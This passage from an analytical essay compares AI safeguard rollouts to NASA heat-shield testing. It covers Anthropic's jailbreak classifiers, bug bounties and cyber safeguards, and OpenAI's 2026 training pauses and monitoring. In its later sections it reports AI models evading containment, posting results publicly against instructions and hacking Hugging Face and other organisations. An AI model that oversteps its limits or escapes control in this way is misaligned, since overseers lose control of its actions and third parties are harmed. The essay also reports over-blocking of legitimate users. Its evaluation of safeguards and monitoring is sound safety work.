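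0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the safeguard cuts the chance of success by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000, though the paper's simulation gives a median closer to 100,000. Over ten steps, the factor is about eight.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but an attacker with a highly effective universal jailbreak would get full answers at every step, and the safeguard's benefit would disappear. Anthropic therefore tested mainly whether anyone could find such a jailbreak.

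### From written rules to a classifier

The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, starts from written rules, called a constitution, that describe forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permit high-school chemistry. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes sample requests and answers on all these subjects. The researchers use software to translate and paraphrase these samples and to rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They train two classifiers on the results and on a separate pool of harmless conversations.

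One classifier checks the user's request. The other scores the answer while Claude is writing it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. The list of permitted subjects helps with this trade-off by showing the classifiers what a harmless question about chemistry looks like. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples based on the list improved robustness by over 40 percent.

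Because the rules are ordinary text, Anthropic can cover a new subject by editing them and generating new examples.

### The trials on older models

Anthropic tested successive versions on models that it did not think needed them.

| | Prototype, 2024 | Revised version | Public demonstration, February 2025 | Bug bounty, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
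| Participants | 183 active | None; automated attacks | 339 | Invited researchers, number not given |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | None | 3,700 | Not given |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | None | One, plus one borderline case | A few potentially effective ones, including from other tests |
| User traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not given | Not given |
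| Extra computing | High, no figure given | 23.7% | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic tested the prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the model to answer ten test questions. Participants submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained such answers to more than six.

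This result is less impressive given the refusal rate. The prototype blocked nearly half of the requests, and a classifier that blocked all of them would have passed the test perfectly.

One report did seem to answer all ten questions, but an implementation error had let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. A real attacker would not have cared which part had failed, so the error was a good reason to test the complete system, which xAI apparently had not done with Grok.

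Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted subjects, generated more training examples, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller model for the classifiers. Refusals fell from 44 percent to 0.38 percentage points, but this overstates the improvement because the revised version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider rules, the improved method refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, still far less than the prototype had.

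The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and could be due to chance. The classifiers had a larger effect on people with legitimate scientific questions. In conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4 percent of requests on top of the 3.6 percent Claude already refused. They also wrongly flagged 26 percent of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

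The paper's main test of the revised version used 10,000 computer-generated attacks and no human attackers. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time without classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. Some of the attacks were new to the classifiers, but a fixed set can't adapt to a refusal as a person can.

### Five clean days and two bad ones

People tested the system again in a public demonstration. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons between 3 and 10 February. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

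If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that no participant had succeeded against the same classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. A short trial could therefore show that the classifiers stopped casual attempts, but not that they would stop a skilled person who kept going.

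The test was in some ways harder on the classifiers than real use would be. Participants learned right away from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it would watch for repeated attacks and respond to them.

In other ways the test was easier for the classifiers to pass. Participants could move on as soon as an answer was accepted, so they had little reason to look for a more detailed one. The prizes were also small compared with what a determined group might spend.

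### Activation with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases a model's protections on what the model can do. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of these kinds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below that threshold, but its progress suggested that a later model might reach it.

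Anthropic decided to put the protections on its next leading model whether or not it had proof that they were necessary. It said this gave it time for "developing, testing, and refining these protections before we needed them". When Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Shortly before the release, Anthropic (2025) invited researchers to attack an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. The programme ran until 18 May, and participants then moved to a new one on Opus 4. According to the safeguards report, this bounty and other tests revealed several ways to extract forbidden information, usually much degraded, and Anthropic had effective remedies for them.

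Four days is a short gap, but Anthropic can change a classifier quickly. It usually has a language model write many variations on a reported attack, then retrains the classifier on them. To test this method, researchers split about 16,000 prompts from previous red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) into an earlier and a later half. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but raised wrongful refusals on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though putting the new classifier into service could take days.

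A late discovery was therefore much more useful to Anthropic than to NASA, whose next Orion heat shield was finished before Artemis I flew.

The thousands of hours of attacks in the demonstration were only indirect evidence for the classifiers on Opus 4. Participants had attacked a chemical-weapons classifier, while the new ones initially covered only biological weapons. The new classifiers were also smaller and designed to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust.

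It tried to close the gap with automated tests. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 percent of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1 percent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. But attacks developed against one classifier are a weaker test of another. The new classifiers also blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 automated attacks based on 25 biology questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Opus 4 supplying the answers.

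Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. NASA could not have accepted a heat shield with a hole in it on a tenth of its flights. Anthropic's figure is easier to defend if a weapons project needs weeks of help, because the company could fix a jailbreak before anyone had finished using it. The safeguards report acknowledges that protection is weaker where a small amount of help is enough, which is consistent with the ten-step version of Sharma and colleagues' calculation.

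### The cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to make the safeguard stronger while using less compute. They first replaced the two classifiers with a combined one that judges each answer together with the request, which took 50 percent more compute. They then added a lighter classifier, which screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the combined one.

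In the final version, a probe screens traffic by applying a simple formula to numbers that Claude already calculates while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines its score with the probe's.

The researchers ran a bounty on each design. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

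| Design | Model protected | Attempts | Serious attacks | Traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

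Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final design, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. They had found four such jailbreaks against the earlier design and one, which took 100 hours to find, against the version that checked the request and answer together.

The final design clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weak. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious attacks, and chance alone would give one or none about 12 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together, which had eight serious attacks where the earlier rate would have produced about 19. That comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the protected model.

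Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025. Their own figures suggest a smaller improvement, since they measured 0.073 percent for the earlier design, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The refusal rate for the final design came from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a new system processes live traffic and its verdicts are recorded without affecting users. This works very well for measuring false alarms and cost, because the requests are real and a mistake harms nobody. Anthropic still needed the paid attackers to measure robustness, since few ordinary users are trying to build weapons and an attack that gets past the classifier leaves no flag.

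No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design that had no probe, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic has continued to start with strict settings and relax them later. It said when launching the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and expected them to block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. With strict initial settings, early mistakes are mostly annoying rather than dangerous. But each relaxation is a new change to a safety measure, and a fall in false alarms does not show whether more attacks are getting through.

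### How closely the trials resemble Apollo 4

The classifiers most resemble the heat shield in that they worked largely independently of what they protected. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the first bounty against different versions of Claude. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one with it. Adding both classifiers cut the figure to 0.5 percent. If the classifiers provide nearly all of the protection, a test on an older model can reveal a lot about how they will work on a newer one.

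Testing early also limited the harm a successful attack could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less able to help with a weapon than Opus 4, and Anthropic had chosen questions for the first bounty whose answers would not be dangerous. A successful attack cost the company some prize money and revealed a flaw it could fix.

The severity of the test is harder to compare. NASA could calculate how much of the design heating rate Apollo 4 had reached, but nobody can calculate what share of all possible attacks 3,700 hours of effort covered, and how much an hour tests the system depends on who is attacking. Anthropic made the trials harsh by giving participants feedback and, in the first bounty, describing the system to them. A safeguard that holds up under those conditions is more likely to stop a real attacker, but the trials don't show how much margin it has.

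Engineers could measure the char on a recovered heat shield, but people can disagree about what counts as a failure of an AI safeguard. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker says he broke the new model's safeguards soon after launch, which Anthropic denies.

### Attackers who learn and models that change

Attackers learn from each trial, whereas earlier flights do not change the conditions of re-entry. Anthropic invited participants in its first bounty back for the one in May 2025, so they brought experience with an earlier version. This made the later test more demanding and means that the 50 hours of February 2025 cannot be taken as a lasting measure of difficulty. In its safeguards report, Anthropic noted that few companies then used such classifiers and predicted that attackers would adapt to them.

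Secrecy can slow attackers' improvement. Anthropic requires bounty participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and not to reveal jailbreaks without permission, even after it has fixed them. But participants still remember what they learned, and the February demonstration was open to anyone. A continuing bounty makes more sense here than a single qualification test, because a clean result becomes less informative as attackers improve.

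The protected model has also changed at almost every stage, which can affect how much harm a successful attack does. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Opus 4 as it answered difficult science questions, its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other.

Anthropic's safeguards report describes a similar effect in a trial with 24 people who had scientific training but no experience in biology. Eight used only the internet, eight used an unguarded model and eight used a guarded model with a working jailbreak. Each group had to plan how to acquire a virus. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better. The jailbreak group had an extra day but did no better than the group with only the internet.

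Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would damage the model's abilities as much. A jailbreak that was nearly useless on the model in the trial might also leave a more capable successor with enough ability to be dangerous, even if the classifiers had not changed.

The newest design makes it harder to apply test results from one model to the next. Anthropic could move the original classifiers between models because they read only text. The probe works on the internal calculations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe, and the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence about that probe.

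## Cyber safeguards in 2026: a less capable model first

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations and said it would try new safeguards on a less capable model first. This time Anthropic already had the dangerous model, whereas it had tested its earlier classifiers on older models without knowing whether the next model would need them.

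| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview and announces the plan |
| Mid-April | Claude Opus 4.7 carries the first trial safeguards |
| Late May | Claude Opus 4.8 follows |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, as capable as Mythos Preview or more so, goes on general release |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
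| August | Anthropic narrows the biology safeguards |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 |

### The plan and the model chosen for it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The model could also write code to exploit such flaws, and an attacker could use that code before anyone fixed them.

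Anthropic therefore limited the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. About a week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic announced that 150 more organisations would join, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

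Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but it was a poor test of safeguards because its members were vetted organisations trying to repair software and had little reason to disguise malicious requests. Anthropic planned to introduce the new safeguards with "an upcoming Claude Opus model" and refine them on that less capable model, where a failure would be less dangerous.

That model was Opus 4.7, released the following week. Anthropic said the model was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, and that the company had experimented during training with reducing those skills in particular. Anthropic expected to learn from how the safeguards performed in real use, and to apply the lessons to a broad release of models as capable as Mythos Preview.

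The safeguards use a classifier to detect and block two kinds of request. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* calls the first "prohibited use", which covers work with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. The second is "high-risk dual use", such as exploiting a software flaw, which security professionals also do to test their own defences. Security professionals can apply through a Cyber Verification Program to have the second kind unblocked.

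### What Anthropic published about the trial

SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge in wrongful blocks that soon frustrated developers and researchers.

Anthropic's announcements give much less detail about the trial than NASA gave about Apollo 4. In April, the company promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing, but that promise concerned vulnerabilities and repairs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said only that it had been improving the safeguards for the past few months and that they were robust enough. Neither that announcement nor the ones about Fable 5's return in July gives the rate of wrongful blocks on Opus 4.7, the number of attacks that got through, or any fault that engineers found in the trial and fixed.

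According to the launch announcement, one outside partner found in laboratory tests that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were more robust than those of any other model it had tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. That suggests the safeguards had improved, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from watching real users.

The second step was small. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, without its safeguards, was somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests, but concluded that the model did not advance overall capabilities beyond Mythos Preview.

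### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Fable 5, with the full safeguards, was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, went to a few trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

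The cyber safeguards use a probe to screen traffic and a classifier to make the final decision, like the version of Constitutional Classifiers that needs less compute. Each model needs its own probe, so a trial on Opus could not have tested the probe for Fable 5.

Separate classifiers cover biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When any classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. A harmless request that is flagged therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. An attacker gets the weaker model, which has its own cyber safeguards.

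Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers tried the cyber safeguards in several ways.

| Test | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks without any attempt to evade the safeguards | The model made no progress | Real attackers would try to evade them |
| Single harmful requests, plain or combined with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques | The model complied with none | Attackers can spread a task over many requests or invent new techniques |
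| Bug bounty lasting over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | The announcement does not give the testers' skill |
| Attacks by outside specialists on long tasks | No universal jailbreak | The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one |

The institute, a government body that tests AI models, had only a brief initial period for its attack. Its progress is more worrying than the bounty's clean result is reassuring, because skilled attackers may succeed only after a long effort, as they did in Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration.

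Anthropic wanted to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before they came into wide use. It did not expect to prevent all of them.

Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a much wider "safety margin" than earlier models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless or doubtful material. The margin is a little like spare thickness in an ablative shield, which keeps minor damage from reaching anything important. But a universal jailbreak would open up everything the classifiers block at once, however wide the margin was.

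### Wrongful blocks and disputed jailbreaks

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on unwarranted disruption. The switches would not affect all users equally, because Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A biologist would run into the safeguards constantly, while an accountant might never see them.

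Claims of jailbreaks appeared almost immediately. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. The best-known claim came from a hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who said he had used several cooperating AI agents to get harmful material about hacking and chemistry. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems.

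The two sides could partly be using different definitions. Anthropic considers it a minor failure if a user gets one answer that the safeguards are meant to block, as long as that answer was in the safety margin. A critic can reasonably object that Anthropic drew the boundary and also decides which side of it each failure falls on.

### The withdrawal of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government placed both configurations under export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

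The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another company's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models.

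This comparison shows that the answers in the report added little danger. It is weaker evidence about the danger of the method, because the researchers might have used the same prompts to find flaws that are harder to detect. Anthropic also had a strong interest in judging the failure minor. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

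Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, and it had started a programme for outside researchers to report new ones.

RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. OpenAI had not planned any restriction, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. The company cooperated but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

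*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's framework for these releases is voluntary only in name. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, also described it as de facto licensing in October. A limited release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it provides little evidence that the safeguards would withstand public use, for the same reason that Project Glasswing provided little.

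### Revisions up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic had promised to reduce wrongful blocks, and it began with biology in August. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the adjustments as part of an effort to address customers' concerns.

Anthropic began letting all Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code, as it did with Opus 5, but chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. The updated cyber safeguards wrongly blocked users less often than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic therefore did not assume that a safeguard that had worked on one model would be enough for a stronger one, even within the same family.

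In October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three tiers of access. Anthropic says anyone can use its generally available models to review code, fix known problems or find flaws in their own source code. The classifiers may still interrupt malware analysis or checks on whether an exploit works. Professionals can apply for fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Verifying applicants helps because a defender and an attacker may type identical requests, which even a better classifier often cannot tell apart.

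### Whether success on a weaker model carries over

In the Opus trial, Anthropic gave ordinary users a model less able to do harm. This was closer to the 1966 flights, in which complete capsules entered the atmosphere well below lunar-return speed, than to Apollo 4, in which NASA flew a shield at lunar-return speed with nobody aboard. The tests of Fable 5 before its launch were a better match for Apollo 4, because people attacked the full-strength model to report its faults. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that such tests can carry risks of their own.

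Evidence about wrongful blocks probably carries over best from Opus to Fable 5. Millions of ordinary coding requests look similar whichever model receives them, so a classifier that wrongly flags debugging as hacking on Opus is likely to do the same on Fable 5. The match is still imperfect, because Fable 5 had a wider safety margin and people give a more capable model longer and more complicated tasks.

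Evidence about attacks carries over less well because different people have a reason to attack each model. Anthropic expected adversaries to work hard to get Mythos-level help, partly because cyberattacks can be profitable. They had much less to gain from Opus 4.7. The older Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards, so anyone satisfied with its level of help could probably have used it instead. A few weeks without a successful attack on Opus 4.7 might mean that its safeguards were strong, or that few skilled people had tried to get past them.

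If an attempted cyberattack using Opus 4.7 failed, the safeguard might have stopped it, or the model might have lacked the skill, since Anthropic had tried to reduce its cyber abilities. A stronger model can carry out more steps of an attack by itself, including searching a network, exploiting a flaw and moving to other machines. An attacker can also divide the work into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic started keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

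One of the most important jobs of Fable 5's classifiers is to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing much of the ordinary vulnerability research that helps defenders. The Opus trial could hardly test this, because a model with deliberately weakened hacking skills would find few vulnerabilities that other models could not. Engineers could use it to check whether a classifier recognised requests about vulnerabilities, but not whether it could tell exceptional discoveries from routine ones.

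Missed jailbreaks also do more harm on a more capable model. The first factor in Anthropic's draft 0-to-4 scale for rating jailbreaks is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that is trivial on Opus 4.7 could be serious on Fable 5, even if the safeguard fails in the same way.

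As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts on each of two models, and the safeguard misses 1 percent of them, so ten attempts succeed on each model. If a success on the stronger model does 100 times as much damage, the developer must cut its miss rate to 0.01 percent to keep total harm the same as on the weaker model. If the stronger model also attracts ten times as many attempts, the rate must fall to 0.001 percent. Even if a trial on the weaker model measured the 1 percent miss rate exactly, the same safeguard could still be badly inadequate for the stronger one.

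Anthropic could tolerate occasional jailbreaks in its weapons safeguards partly because a weapons project would need weeks of help. Anthropic would have less time to respond to a cyberattack, and an attacker who learned of a software flaw from the model would still know about it after Anthropic withdrew the model. Its draft scale allows a higher rating for a single answer that reveals a new, critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak behind it is narrow or unreliable.

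Anthropic could measure how well its Opus trials predict later results. It could record every successful attack on an Opus safeguard, repeat the attacks on the next Fable model before release, and publish the share that still worked. It would also need to report which attacks worked only on the stronger model, since a trial on the weaker model would have missed them.

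## OpenAI's pauses in 2026: when the test stage carries the risk

NASA could treat its uncrewed flights as low-stakes tests because a failed heat shield would have destroyed an empty capsule. Testing an unreleased AI model can do harm outside the company, even when the model runs on the company's own computers and has no customers yet. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models after some of its models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. In one case, they broke into another company's systems.

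### Faults that appeared in staff use

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had let some employees use a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways pre-release tests had not caught. Previous models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then published the results on a public website.

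The results, a faster way to train a small language model, were harmless. But stopping a model does not retrieve what it has already sent out. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, yet other people had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries in a public contest cited it, including one written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, though it gives no counts. Like the vacuum tests of Apollo 6's fuel lines, the replays were good evidence about a known fault but much weaker evidence about unknown ones.

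OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. Staged deployment had worked much as intended, because a small group of users encountered the faults before a large one did. Its success also depended on the first failures being mild.

### The July break-in

By then, OpenAI was already dealing with a worse failure. In early July, it was measuring how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could see their full abilities. They evaded the controls isolating them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

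Leaving the crew off Apollo 4 made the flight safer and hardly changed the heat on the shield. OpenAI could not make its test safer with so little effect on what it measured. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try, so the company removed protections that a released version would have had. The Artemis II astronauts had followed the heat-shield investigation and agreed to fly, but OpenAI's test also put Hugging Face at risk without its agreement.

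Research can be riskier than ordinary use for other reasons. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises three that OpenAI gave in November. Research models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. An internal trial keeps out malicious customers, but the model's own behaviour can still be dangerous.

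TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* notes that Anthropic admitted its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### The August pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered danger before release. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 7 August, the company concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. It defines Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

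On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold.

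Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were to pause the run if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches.

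Anthropic, the other leading developer, did not follow with a pause of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios also reports that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep its pause short, much as NASA had reasons to skip a third uncrewed Saturn V flight.

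### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep its training environment offline and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The access was limited, and TechSpot's account mentions no damage.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this alert was in the most serious category, staff took about five times as long as the August rules allowed.

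OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume after confirming its repairs and attacking the system again. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with further changes to the training. According to 日本時事新聞, engineers added blocks in two independent layers, so that one mistake alone could no longer let a model out.

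The incident came a month after OpenAI described stronger isolation designed to survive a single failure. The company had only started to introduce those controls in August, so the gap may have been in an environment it had not finished rebuilding. Either way, the incident revealed faults in both the barrier and the mechanism for stopping a model that got through it.

### Containment and the 35-second halt

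OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring for research models because it does not yet trust their training to prevent harm. Its most advanced models now train without a connection to the internet, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

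A central system can also stop any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system goes down. The halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a working stop function.

The 35 seconds run from the decision to halt and exclude the time taken to detect the misbehaviour. If detection took 15 minutes, as it may have done in September, the halt would add only about 4 percent to that time. Fifteen minutes could still be too long for a large run. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and that many agents do 2,500 agent-hours of work in 15 minutes.

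### Evidence required at each review

A model must pass a safety review before employees use it in their ordinary work, and another before the public does. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| | From research to staff use | From staff use to release |
|---|---|---|
| New exposure | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Many more users and tasks, including people who want to cause harm |
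| Evidence about the model | Tests for specific failures, such as evading restrictions, and replays of past coding work | Broader behaviour and safety tests, and a check of alerts from staff use |
| Evidence about safeguards | Tests of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour | Automated attacks, and outside testing for the most capable models |

OpenAI considers the first move a major change in risk because a model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Fewer people can misuse the model during staff use than after public release, but the model can reach more of the company's sensitive systems.

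日本時事新聞's account lists the kinds of test but not the scores a model needs to pass. Without those scores, outsiders cannot tell whether a review is demanding. OpenAI also judges its own evidence. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, its leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By contrast, in April 2025 it launched an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

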